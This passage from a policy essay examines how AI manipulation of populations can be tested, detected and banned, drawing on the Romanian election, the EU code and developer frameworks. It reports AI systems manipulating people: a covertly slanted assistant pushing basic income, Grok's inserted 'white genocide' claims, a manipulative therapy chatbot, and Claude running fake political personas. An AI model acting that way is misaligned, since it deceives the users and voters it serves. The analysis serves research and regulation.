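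Regulators most want to know whether a system could persuade someone to commit suicide, take their life savings or change the result of an election. No ethics committee would approve an experiment that risked these harms. Akbulut and colleagues therefore invented the charities, investment funds and supplements in their experiments, and the most anyone could lose was a bonus of a few dollars. They had to mislead participants about this, and explained the deception afterwards with a video and a compulsory quiz.

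Other teams have set similar limits. Shen and colleagues excluded self-harm, illegal acts and severe coercion, and they warn that their data may underestimate manipulation when the stakes are higher. Smith and colleagues, who tested a display that exposes a chatbot's tactics, stress that such experiments must not cause users long-term harm.

Experiments with small stakes could overstate or understate a system's ability to manipulate people. People might think much harder before investing their savings than before staking a dollar. Someone who is desperate or lonely, though, might be far easier to manipulate than a paid volunteer having one conversation. Car makers have a similar problem with crash-test dummies, but engineers could calibrate the dummies against data on real injuries. Nobody has comparable data to estimate how many ruined lives or changed votes a 10-point change of opinion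 in an experiment would correspond to.

The tests also focus on one person at a time. Akbulut and colleagues say their method only partly addresses manipulation of groups or societies and doesn't cover people using AI to write material for influence campaigns.

### What developers and the EU require

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for manipulation in September 2025. The current wording is in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April 2026. *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026) described the same arrangements in September 2026. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe additional harm can reasonably be expected. The company calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

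An earlier alert threshold is supposed to warn Google that a model is approaching the main threshold. Experts then assess the model and plan a response, which could include safeguards or, if they think the danger is still distant, a higher alert threshold. If a model reaches the main threshold, Google can still release it once an internal body accepts a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. That body may consider whether rival models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards.

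The framework also recommends protecting such a model against theft by insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It argues against more expensive security because manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself. That seems reasonable for a visible campaign, but less so for a slant that nobody has noticed.

Google DeepMind concluded in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro was not close to the alert threshold. The company relied mainly on an experiment with 610 people, because the threshold concerns what a model can achieve. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not detectably better at changing beliefs or behaviour.

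The experiment was too small to show much about societal manipulation. It compared 421 people who talked to an AI with 189 who read cards. For an outcome that about half of people show, groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 12 percentage points or more, but a shift of 1 or 2 points can decide a close election. The report's text also gives no figure for the alert threshold, so outsiders can't check how far below it the model was. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April update, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

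OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 because the revised framework covered only severe harms, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and the company thought persuasion did not fit. Persuasion had been one of the framework's four risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of influence operations. Those measures address misuse, but they don't require a test of how persuasive a model is before release. Other developers do run such tests. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), for example, includes harmful manipulation in its assessment of dangerous capabilities.

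The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, requires signatories always to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. The code is voluntary, but developers of the most powerful models can use it to show that they meet their binding duties under the AI Act to evaluate and reduce systemic risks. Its description of harmful manipulation covers distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, which is much closer to societal manipulation than Article 5(1)(a) is. OpenAI signed the code months after dropping persuasion from its own framework, committing itself to assess the risk in Europe. Meta refused to sign, but the Act's duties still apply to it.

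Signatories to the code must evaluate a model before they put it on the EU market, decide whether its risks are acceptable and send a report to the AI Office. But each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, within the code's general requirements, so the code gives regulators evidence about manipulation but does not define how much is unacceptable.

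## How can manipulation of a population be detected while it is happening?

A company can change a chatbot's hidden instructions the day after it passes its tests, and anyone can start a network of fake accounts. Regulators therefore also have to look for manipulation in systems that people already use. Proof that a campaign exists does not show that it changed anybody's mind, and a swing in the polls does not show what caused it. A complete case needs four findings, and each depends on different methods:

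| What investigators have to show | Main methods | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A campaign or slant exists | Audits with test accounts, repeated questions to chatbots, analysis of coordinated accounts | Honest supporters also coordinate, and people disagree about what is neutral |
| Someone is responsible | Internal documents, payment records, account data | Companies hold most of the evidence |
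| People changed | Surveys that question the same people more than once | Opinions shift for many reasons |
| The system caused the change | Platform experiments with an unexposed group | Small effects need very large groups |

The law determines how many of these four things an authority must know before it can act. Under a ban on techniques, it could act once it knew that a hidden slant existed and who had put it there. Under a ban on effects, it would need to know all four, and the election might be over by then.

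### Testing feeds and chatbots from outside

Researchers audit a feed by setting up software-controlled test accounts that differ in only one feature, such as the party whose videos they watch, and recording what the platform recommends to each. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) reports 323 experiments of this kind in New York, Texas and Georgia, in which the accounts viewed about 394,000 videos. Accounts that started with Republican videos received about 11.8 per cent more recommendations from their own side than Democratic accounts did from theirs. Democratic accounts received about 7.5 per cent more recommendations from the opposing side than Republican accounts did.

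The audit is good evidence that TikTok's software treated the two groups differently. It doesn't show that anybody at TikTok wanted this, because the software could have learned it from how real users behaved. It also can't show whether the videos persuaded anyone, because test accounts have no opinions to change.

Auditors can question a chatbot in much the same way. They ask about each party in matching words, repeat every question because the answers vary by chance, and have people rate the replies without knowing which model wrote them. They also need to word the questions carefully, because in 2024 a team led by Paul Röttger found that models changed their answers to a popular political quiz when the researchers rephrased it or stopped forcing a choice between fixed options.

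Reading a random sample of conversations is a poor way to find a slant that rarely appears. In the eight-week experiment on stealth persuasion, the assistant with the hidden goal mentioned basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations. An auditor who read 50 of them would have an 18 per cent chance of seeing no mention of it (0.966⁵⁰). Asking the assistant directly about basic income would probably reveal the slant much sooner, but the auditor would have to know to ask about it.

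Auditors also need a standard of neutrality, which is hard to agree on. If one party has built more homes, a truthful assistant will make it look better on housing. A sudden change in an assistant's answers is easier to interpret, since the parties' records don't change overnight. In May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people on X asked it about unrelated subjects. Users noticed within hours, but they needed xAI to tell them the cause. The company said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, and it started publishing the instructions.

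### Finding accounts that act together

To find a coordinated network, analysts link two accounts whenever they share the same post within a short time or publish very similar text. A few links are weak evidence of coordination because people often react to the same news, but dozens of accounts that repeatedly post in these ways together stand out as a cluster. *Political Narratives in the 2024 Moldovan Presidential Election* (2026) uses both kinds of link to study which messages spread during that campaign. Videos are harder to compare than text because two videos can share a script or a soundtrack and still look quite different. *Detecting Coordinated Behaviour on Video-First Platforms* (2025) addresses this problem.

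When fake accounts are rare, even an accurate detector can flag more real accounts than fake ones. Suppose that 1 per cent of a platform's 10 million accounts are fake, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of them but wrongly flags 2 per cent of real accounts. It would catch 95,000 of the 100,000 fakes but also flag 198,000 of the 9.9 million real accounts, so only about a third of the 293,000 flagged accounts would be fake.

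Catching every fake would raise the share of flagged accounts that are fake only to 34 per cent. Cutting the false alarm rate from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent would raise it to 91 per cent. At the 2 per cent rate, a platform that suspended every flagged account in the week of an election would silence 198,000 real people, which might do more damage than the fakes.

A flag is therefore better used as a reason for a second check. If that check had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, about 96 per cent of the accounts that failed both would be fake. In practice the errors would overlap (a retired activist who posts all day might fail both), so the figure would be lower.

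### Did opinions change, and what changed them?

Detecting a shift of 1 percentage point takes a very large experiment. Researchers usually plan an experiment so that it has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that is really there, called 80 per cent power, and only a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if there is none. The number of people they need in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

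where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that support a candidate in the two groups, 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. For a rise from 50 to 51 per cent, this is 7.85 × 0.4999 ÷ 0.0001, or about 39,200 people in each group. The two groups together would need slightly more people than the 76,977 who took part in the largest set of experiments on AI persuasion. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, a half-point shift needs four times as many, about 157,000 in each group.

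Surveying the same people before and after the manipulation would make it easier to detect. If their two answers had a correlation of 0.9, researchers could remove about four fifths of the random variation, and about 7,500 people in each group would be enough. But nobody has a reason to pay for the first survey, because it has to take place before the manipulation starts. Regulators who wanted this evidence would need to maintain a large, permanent panel of citizens.

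To find out why opinion moved, a platform can keep a randomly chosen group on the old version of a feed or assistant and compare their opinions with everyone else's. A platform with 10 million users could hold back 39,200, which is only about 0.4% of them. Like the feed experiments, this comparison would miss effects that spread from one group to the other. Platforms already run similar comparisons to decide which features to keep, though they normally measure clicks and time spent rather than political opinions.

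### Researchers' access to platform data

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act is supposed to let outsiders use data from the largest platforms and search engines to study those services' effects. Researchers apply directly to the company for public data, such as posts and view counts, but need a national regulator to vet them for access to internal data. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, guidance from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, explains that applicants for vetting must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The data must also be necessary for studying a systemic risk in the EU or a company's efforts to reduce it.

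Goanta, Zannettou and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Data Standoff*, describe the procedure for internal data:

1. The researchers apply to the regulator in their own country or in the country where the platform is established.
2. The regulator in the platform's country, which is usually Ireland, decides whether they qualify and how they should receive the data.
3. It sends the platform a formal request.
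4. The platform provides the data or asks the regulator to amend the request, and the two sides can go to mediation.

Goanta and colleagues also point out that researchers have to specify the data they want, but can't know what a company collects until they have access. Companies are supposed to publish catalogues of their data to help with this. Bruns (2026) describes the catalogues so far as superficial in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, notes on a conference speech by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. Researchers have also asked for the results of platforms' own experiments on users, which could show whether a change in ranking changed users' behaviour.

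The route to internal data opened in October 2025 and has been slow. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Bruns says they had still not approved any in mid-September. Goanta, an early applicant, and Anda Iamnitchi reflect on the rejection of their request in *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026).

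Researchers' access to public data depends heavily on the company. Bruns's blog, Snurblog, reports that X turned down about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters. X was fined in December 2025, partly for failing to provide this access.

According to Bruns, ChatGPT now counts as a very large search engine under the Act because it can search the web. That removes some of the doubt about whether these duties can apply to an assistant, and in principle it lets vetted researchers request internal data from OpenAI. But an application takes many months, far longer than the few weeks of an election campaign, so for now Article 40 is a way to investigate manipulation after it has happened.

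### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with 22.94 per cent of the vote. Polls had put him below 1 per cent at the start of that month. They put him at 6.2 per cent in mid-November and 10.6 per cent a few days before the vote, according to a declassified note by the domestic intelligence service, the SRI (2024). The SRI attributed his rise to a coordinated campaign, mainly on TikTok. The Constitutional Court annulled the whole election on 6 December, two days before the run-off.

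There is good evidence that coordinated campaigns existed. In one of them, about 130 influencers made videos from a script about the qualities of a future president, without naming a candidate. Many comments under the videos then named Georgescu. In a declassified note, the interior ministry (MAI) reported signs that some of the commenting accounts were fake and concluded that most of the influencers didn't know whom they were promoting.

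Meanwhile, real supporters coordinated their posts through the messaging service Telegram. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate preceded by Telegram and TikTok engagement* (2024) notes that such coordination is not illegal in itself, and reports that Georgescu's main hashtags drew 1.4 billion views. That is about 74 views for each of Romania's 19 million people, but many views came from other countries, and a view may last only a moment.

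It is much less clear who was responsible. The influencer campaign turned out to be the work of an agency hired by the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate. Euronews (2024) quotes a source at the tax authority who was shocked that public money given to the party had promoted someone else. The agency said it would ask prosecutors to investigate whether anyone had hijacked its campaign.

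The investigative outlet VSquare reported in 2025 that nobody had yet been able to prove the Russian influence that Romania's domestic intelligence service, the SRI, had alluded to. That September, Romania's prosecutor general publicly accused Russia of a hybrid campaign.

TikTok reported that a network of 27,217 accounts, run through a seller of fake engagement, had tried to promote Georgescu and the AUR party by posting comments in bulk, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026). But it also told the authorities it had found no evidence of an alleged coordinated network of 25,000 accounts, as bne IntelliNews' *US Republicans accuse European Commission of election interference* reports. These may be different networks, since TikTok dated the activity of the 27,217 accounts to December, after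 Georgescu had already won the first round.

TikTok's denial became public when Republican staff on a congressional committee subpoenaed internal documents from the company and used them in the House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), which accuses the Commission of censorship. In the staff's view, the EU had interfered in the election, not Russia. President Nicușor Dan replied that Russian meddling had never been confined to one platform (Ernst, 2026, *US report accuses European Commission of interference in 2024 Romanian elections*). The documents are useful, but the staff chose which ones to publish in support of an argument, and TikTok had an obvious interest in denying that anyone had abused its platform.

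Nobody has shown how many votes the campaigns changed. The polls are decent evidence that opinion shifted at the same time as the activity on TikTok. But popular candidates also attract more views, so the views may have been a result of his rise as well as a cause. To tell how much the videos changed opinion, investigators would need TikTok's records of who saw them and when, and a comparison with similar voters who did not. Journalists had to collect what they could from outside the platform, and Goanta and colleagues note that the intelligence agencies did not make clear how they had investigated it.

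If a campaign has broken electoral law, a court may not need to know how many votes changed as a result, but the court does need evidence that other people can examine. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, said that courts should not annul an election solely on the basis of classified intelligence.

The European Commission opened an inquiry into TikTok in December 2024. In October 2026 the inquiry was still open, with no finding against the company (Hodea, 2026, *TikTok riscă o amendă de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri*). In November the Commission told TikTok to change its feed, but that decision concerned a "rabbit hole effect" (Euronews, 2026, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*).

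Detection was quicker before the repeat election in May 2025. Democracy Reporting International's *323 murky accounts and one denied candidacy* found 323 TikTok accounts impersonating candidates or parties in five weeks of monitoring. Impersonation is much easier to establish than influence, because a monitor only has to check whether an account belongs to the candidate or party it names.

### How far an operation spreads

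Since investigators can seldom measure changed minds, they often measure reach instead. Nimmo (2020), in *The Breakout Scale*, proposed a way to compare influence operations using evidence that is available as soon as they post. Nimmo divides them into six categories:

| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
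| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media repeat it |
| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people repeat it |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

The scale helps investigators decide which operations need urgent attention, and it shows how much journalists and politicians can help an operation by repeating its claims. But it doesn't measure persuasion. If the Romanian campaign was an influence operation, it belongs in Category Six because a court annulled an election in response, whether or not the videos changed any votes.

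*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale works well for operations that try to go viral but is limited for others. For example, a campaign that quietly persuaded twenty legislators could matter a great deal and still be rated Category One.

### An operation that used Claude

Anthropic described a quieter campaign in April 2025. A commercial operator had used Anthropic's model Claude to run more than 100 accounts on Facebook and X for clients. Each account had an invented personality and its own political views. Claude wrote comments in character and decided whether the account should like, share, answer or ignore a particular post. Earlier operations had mostly used language models to write text and left such decisions to people.

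The accounts served at least four campaigns, which had different political aims and targeted audiences that included Europeans, Iranians and Kenyans. They mostly promoted moderate views and tried to build relationships over time. They interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral.

Anthropic could see the instructions given to Claude, so there is little doubt that the operation existed. It banned the accounts that had used Claude. It thought the campaigns resembled the work of states but could not confirm who was paying for them. The evidence also doesn't show whether the people who talked to the operation's accounts changed their minds. Developers and platforms would need to share information to see the whole operation, because a developer can see what its model wrote but only the platform can see who read it.

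More recent cases show a wider range of uses. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) reports that Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns, and that a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, part of Russia's state media, used it to mass-produce articles. It is still uncertain whether such campaigns influence public opinion.

### Warnings about AI-run networks

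Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues warned in *Science* in January 2026 about "malicious AI swarms", networks of AI agents that would need much less human direction. Such agents could keep up convincing identities for months, join existing communities and adjust their messages according to how people responded. The researchers worry most that one operator could use a swarm to create a false consensus. They propose an international observatory to collect evidence on these networks, because each platform can observe only the activity on its own service.

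The operation that Anthropic found had some of these features in a basic form, but there is little sign so far that AI-run networks work. Tadepalli points out that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject, published in 2024, scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale. Many of the operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, has since found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be allowed to sell to China, but Tadepalli doubts that they persuaded anybody.

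This record should count against the more dramatic warnings, but it includes only operations that somebody caught, and clumsy ones are presumably easier to catch. Investigators could estimate how many were missed by using a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose two teams search the same platform separately, one finds 60 networks, the other finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's networks, so it probably found about half of all networks on the platform, which implies a total of about 100. The teams have found 80 between them, so about 20 remain undetected. This estimate is probably too low, because a network that is hard for one team to find is likely to be hard for the other as well.

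## How could a ban be worded, and what are the objections to it?

Investigators can act only against systems that the law prohibits, so the wording of a ban matters as much as the means of detecting a breach. A government could base a ban on technique, purpose, effect or capability, and could write each version in a sentence:

- Technique: nobody may operate an AI system that influences people through subliminal cues, a false identity or an aim that the operator hides from them.
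- Purpose: nobody may build or operate an AI system in order to change the beliefs or behaviour of a large population.
- Effect: nobody may operate an AI system that substantially changes a population's beliefs or behaviour, or makes its groups more hostile to one another.
- Capability: nobody may release an AI system that is better at changing people's minds than expert human persuaders.

Four systems show how these clauses differ. A health ministry's chatbot, which carries the ministry's name, uses accurate information to encourage vaccination. A party's canvassing bot tells voters at the start which party it works for. An assistant seems neutral, but its owner has secretly tuned it to favour a party. A feed makes users more hostile to their political opponents because hostile posts get clicks, although nobody at the company wanted this. A sensible law would allow the ministry's chatbot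 and the party's canvassing bot.

| Clause | Health chatbot | Labelled party bot | Secretly tuned assistant | Hostile feed | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Legal | Legal | Banned | Missed | Hidden instructions, training records, transcripts |
| Purpose | Wrongly banned | Wrongly banned | Banned | Missed | What the operator wanted |
| Effect | Wrongly banned if it works | Wrongly banned if it works | Missed if the shift is too small to measure | Banned if the effect is large enough | Large experiments with an unexposed group |
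| Capability | Wrongly banned if it runs on a leading model | Wrongly banned if it runs on a leading model | Banned if the model is strong enough, slanted or not | Missed | Contests against human experts |

The purpose clause is too broad because ministries and parties exist partly to change what people think. Global Partners Digital avoids this by referring to systems designed to "manipulate", but an inspector then needs a definition of manipulation, which raises the question of technique again. The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* avoids the need for a definition by listing a few forbidden purposes, such as encouraging suicide. Legislators couldn't write a similar list for elections, because it is legitimate to encourage people to vote for any legal party.

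A ban by effect would punish the party for using its canvassing bot if the bot worked. An effect clause suits the feed better than the other clauses do, but experiments have found changes of only a degree or two in warmth towards opponents, which a court might not call substantial. New York's legislators have considered an effect clause for harm to individuals, in bill S 5668. According to FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, the bill would fine a chatbot's provider when a "misleading" or "harmful" reply "results in" demonstrable harm to the user. FIRE calls the bill "breathtakingly broad" because the government would judge which statements were false.

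The capability clause would probably ban the leading assistants already, even for harmless uses such as finding recipes. AI has already beaten champion debaters, but limiting the length and speed of its messages removed its lead, so the same model could be legal in one app and illegal in another. A ban on a tool can also cover far more than its drafters meant. xAI is suing over Minnesota's new ban on "nudification" technology, and a post in *strict scrutiny*, Masnick and Gellis's collection of posts from the blog Techdirt, condemns such apps but still calls the law "ridiculously overbroad".

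The technique clause gives the right result in three of the four cases but doesn't cover the feed. It would also let the party's bot overwhelm voters with facts they have no time to check. It might cover the health chatbot if the ministry gave the chatbot a nurse's name and photograph, though that seems fair.

Legislators can combine clauses. Each condition they add protects honest persuaders but also makes violations harder to prove. The EU requires both a technique and significant harm, so the secretly tuned assistant would probably fall outside its prohibition.

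### What the Athens Roundtable proposed

On 4 December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed red lines behind closed doors at the Athens Roundtable, held that year in London. They included people from governments, AI safety institutes and AI companies. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises the discussion and reports that its proposals drew notable support but not full consensus.

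Participants discussed prohibiting the deployment of systems with "superhuman persuasion" abilities that come from behavioural targeting or psychological profiling. Under such a ban, a developer could not release to the public a system that had shown it could shift beliefs, or make users romantically attached to it, on a scale that threatened the autonomy of a large proportion of them.

This wording mixes capability with effect, and both parts have gaps. Profiling has added little to AI persuasion in experiments, so a clause that required profiling could miss a chatbot that was superhuman at persuasion without it. Requiring an effect on "a large proportion" of users would also exclude a system like Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot, which manipulated only a small minority.

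The participants' other idea is more useful. They identified "secret loyalty" as a key feature that distinguishes unacceptable persuasion. A system has this feature if someone covertly designed it to serve its provider or deployer rather than its users. The secretly tuned assistant qualifies, but the party's bot does not because it is openly loyal to the party. An inspector can look for secret loyalty in instructions and training records without measuring anyone's opinions. The word "secret" is essential because nearly every commercial product serves its provider to some extent. It is unclear whether the feed qualifies, because its aim is only partly hidden.

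Participants found it hard to define "material" manipulation, or to prove that a system had caused a particular psychological harm, because effects differ between people and are often delayed. They suggested "uplift studies", which compare what people can do alone, what they can do with AI, and what AI can do by itself. Such a study could show that a model makes a propagandist more effective, but not that a particular propagandist had changed an election. Several participants worried that if governments accept the industry's demand for "quantifiable evidence" before they act, they may never deal with harms to society.

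### Can companies know what is forbidden?

A vague ban is unfair to companies that want to obey it and can also harm their users. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, written for the American think tank TechFreedom, cites the 1959 case of a Los Angeles bookseller convicted over an obscene book. The Supreme Court reasoned that if booksellers were liable for every book in stock, they would sell fewer books, and the public would lose access to legal ones. An AI company facing a large fine for "manipulation" might similarly have its chatbot refuse to discuss immigration or abortion.

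*The Right Not To Be Manipulated* (Sunstein, 2025) supports a moral right against manipulation but warns that a legal version risks being both vague and too broad. Cass Sunstein would probably start by prohibiting the worst practices, on the principle that some manipulation is a form of theft. That principle fits a chatbot that tricks someone out of her savings. It is less clear how it applies to the secretly tuned assistant, unless a vote counts as something that can be stolen.

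Legislators can also borrow a definition that courts already use. A draft bill in the Texas Legislature based its rule against circumventing informed decision-making on the state's deceptive trade practices law. Under the draft, an AI system shall not "intentionally" use such practices, which attributes the intention to the software. Borrowed definitions are clearer but keep their original limits. Consumer law, for example, covers purchases rather than votes.

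### Freedom of expression in the United States

A ban would be hardest to defend in American courts, because the First Amendment protects speech more strongly than most countries' laws do. A law that restricts speech because of its content normally has to pass "strict scrutiny", which means the government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary.

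Barthold makes two arguments that AI output deserves this protection. The first is that people have a right to receive information, whoever or whatever produced it. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the post office hold back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a postcard asking for it. Barthold argues that if Americans may read the *Peking Review* without asking permission, they may also read what a chatbot writes. The second argument is that AI companies exercise editorial control, as newspapers do, when they choose training data, objectives and safeguards. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the Supreme Court described social media companies' decisions about what to remove or demote as protected editorial activity.

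These arguments would almost certainly protect the party's labelled bot. They may also protect the secretly tuned assistant, because a newspaper can favour a party without telling its readers why it chose each story.

The reply is that the First Amendment has never protected every kind of deception. Pearlstein (2022), in *Democracy Harms and the First Amendment*, points out that American law has long punished some lies, including perjury, lies to government officials, defamation and commercial deception. Even FIRE's *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems*, which criticizes new AI laws, notes that states can already restrict fraud and defamation. Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, argues that whether the First Amendment allows a rule depends on what the rule tries to do and how enforcing it would affect speech. A law might therefore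 leave the owner free to run a partisan assistant and forbid only the false claim that it is neutral. That claim would have to be harmful as well as false, since the Supreme Court has protected even false boasts about military medals.

Courts have not resolved whether a chatbot's output is speech. After a teenager killed himself, his mother sued Character.AI, whose chatbot he had been talking to. The judge let most of her claims proceed without deciding the question, and the case later settled. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that leaving chatbots unprotected would let governments restrict the viewpoints people can find through them. Matthew Bergman of the Social Media Victims Law Center replies that a chatbot's output isn't meant to communicate anyone's thoughts.

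*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) advises policymakers to assume strong protection for AI-generated content anyway, so that their rules survive a lawsuit. It adds that courts have allowed rules aimed at what software does rather than at its message, such as rules on programs that help people make untraceable guns. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) also expects courts to protect AI-generated content under current doctrine, but treats this as a fault in the doctrine, which now blocks laws meant to protect children and elections.

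Feeds may have less protection than chatbots. On 5 August 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block a California law that restricts personalised feeds for minors. He ruled that a personalised feed is "merely a mirror" of users' own perceived interests, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*. In his view, a platform expresses a value when it bans posts about self-harm, but not when an algorithm predicts that someone will watch a cat video. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticises the ruling for relying on a question that the Supreme Court deliberately left open in *Moody*. In September the platforms asked an appeals court to block the law, according to MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026).

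Under Davila's reasoning, a company that deliberately promoted a party's posts could defend itself against a ban on manipulation by saying it was expressing an opinion. A company whose feed spreads hostility because it maximises clicks regardless of content would have little protection, even though most definitions of manipulation treat deliberate, hidden steering as worse.

### Freedom of thought

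Human rights law also contains an argument for a ban. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on civil liberties, lets governments limit freedom of expression for reasons such as public safety, but it allows no limits on freedom of thought, even in an emergency. If manipulation violates freedom of thought, a government doesn't have to weigh that violation against a company's commercial interests.

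Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's independent expert on freedom of religion or belief, set out what this right might cover in a report to the General Assembly. Shaheed (2021), in *Freedom of thought*, notes that the treaty's drafters did not want to prohibit moral or intellectual persuasion. Parents, advertisers and governments influence people all the time. He suggests judging possible manipulation case by case, using four main factors:

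- whether the person freely gave informed consent
- whether a reasonable person would be aware of the intended influence
- whether the influencer has much more power and uses it to promote one view and exclude others
- whether the influence causes or is meant to cause harm.

The secretly tuned assistant does badly on the first three. Harm is harder to show, but Shaheed reports that some experts think harm only makes a violation worse, so influence that undermines rational decision-making can violate the right even if the result is good. Adopting this view would remove the main obstacle to applying the EU's prohibition to the assistant. The health ministry's chatbot passes as long as it is open about its purpose. It is unclear whether the feed passes, because users agree to use it without knowing why they see particular posts.

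So far this is mostly theory. The UN's Human Rights Committee has almost never decided a case on freedom of thought, preferring to rely on other rights, and the European Court of Human Rights has also avoided it. This may be partly because the right is absolute. No justification can excuse a violation, so judges have a strong incentive to define violations very narrowly.

### Who decides what is manipulation?

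A government could use a ban against its opponents. A July 2025 order by President Trump requires AI models used by the federal government not to "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). "Manipulate" here seems to mean little more than giving answers the government considers biased. Barthold thinks the order may be constitutional because it covers only the government's own tools, but asks readers to imagine a president they dislike applying such a rule to every chatbot.

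International experts share this worry. Khan (2021), the UN's expert on free expression, finds in *Disinformation and freedom of opinion and expression* that governments' responses to disinformation have harmed human rights. Shaheed relays a warning that states might use a duty to protect free thought as an excuse to control the media.

Careful wording can reduce this danger. An inspector who enforces the technique clause looks for a hidden instruction and doesn't have to judge whether the message is true or good for society. The effect clause would be much easier to abuse, because an opposition party that wins supporters has changed people's beliefs, and a government can describe almost any protest movement as raising hostility. Even with a neutral clause, officials could choose to inspect only companies that criticise them. A legislature could require random inspections and published reasons,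 let companies appeal to the courts, and apply the ban to ministries as well, but these safeguards work only where courts are already independent.

### Lost benefits, uncertain harms

A ban could prevent useful persuasion. AI can talk people out of false conspiracy theories, and a chatbot that persuaded hesitant parents to vaccinate might save lives. The effect and capability clauses would put such uses at risk, but the technique clause shouldn't, since such persuasion rarely requires deception. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, a model limited to accurate claims still debunked conspiracy theories well.

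Critics can also say that the harm is unproven, because the experiments closest to ordinary use have found small effects or none. Supporters of a ban reply that governments often act before the evidence is complete. Randolph and Rotenberg note that American regulators banned lawn darts in 1988 after only a few deaths, and later banned powdered medical gloves because of the risk of injury. They argue that waiting for more deaths would have been a failure of duty.

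Lawn dart injuries are easy to recognise, and a country loses very little by banning lawn darts. Persuasion, however, is essential to democracy, so a mistaken ban on it would do serious harm. Precaution therefore supports a narrow rule much better than a broad one. Society would lose almost nothing by banning secretly partisan assistants, even if they turned out to be harmless, but it would lose a great deal by banning all persuasive chatbots if those turned out to be harmless.

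Similarly, Global Partners Digital reserves red lines for harms that are inherent in a system's purpose, which no safeguard could make acceptable, and leaves other harms to better design and oversight. The feed calls for better design and oversight, because its owner could change the ranking and keep the service.

### Foreign governments and companies that leave

A foreign intelligence service will not obey another country's ban, and it can run a downloadable model on its own computers. In the United States, the Supreme Court's ruling on communist propaganda also makes it hard to stop willing readers from receiving the service's messages. In 2025 the Court did uphold a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market, but it based its decision on the collection of users' data, not on the danger of propaganda.

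Still, a foreign operation usually needs companies that a government can regulate, such as the platforms that carry its posts. A ban could require these companies to act once they know about the operation. A ban would be more effective against a popular assistant whose owner wants customers in the country, though some owners might leave rather than comply. According to The Future Society, participants at the Athens Roundtable feared that companies would withdraw from strict countries, or threaten to, and that governments would compete to have the weakest rules. The participants thought a worldwide treaty was unlikely for now. They preferred to start with model laws that countries could adapt and with joint enforcement of existing data protection, consumer and competition law.

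A ban that can't be enforced abroad may have limited effect, but that doesn't justify allowing domestic companies to build AI systems for mass manipulation. Countries prohibit fraud even though many fraudsters operate from overseas.

### Narrower rules

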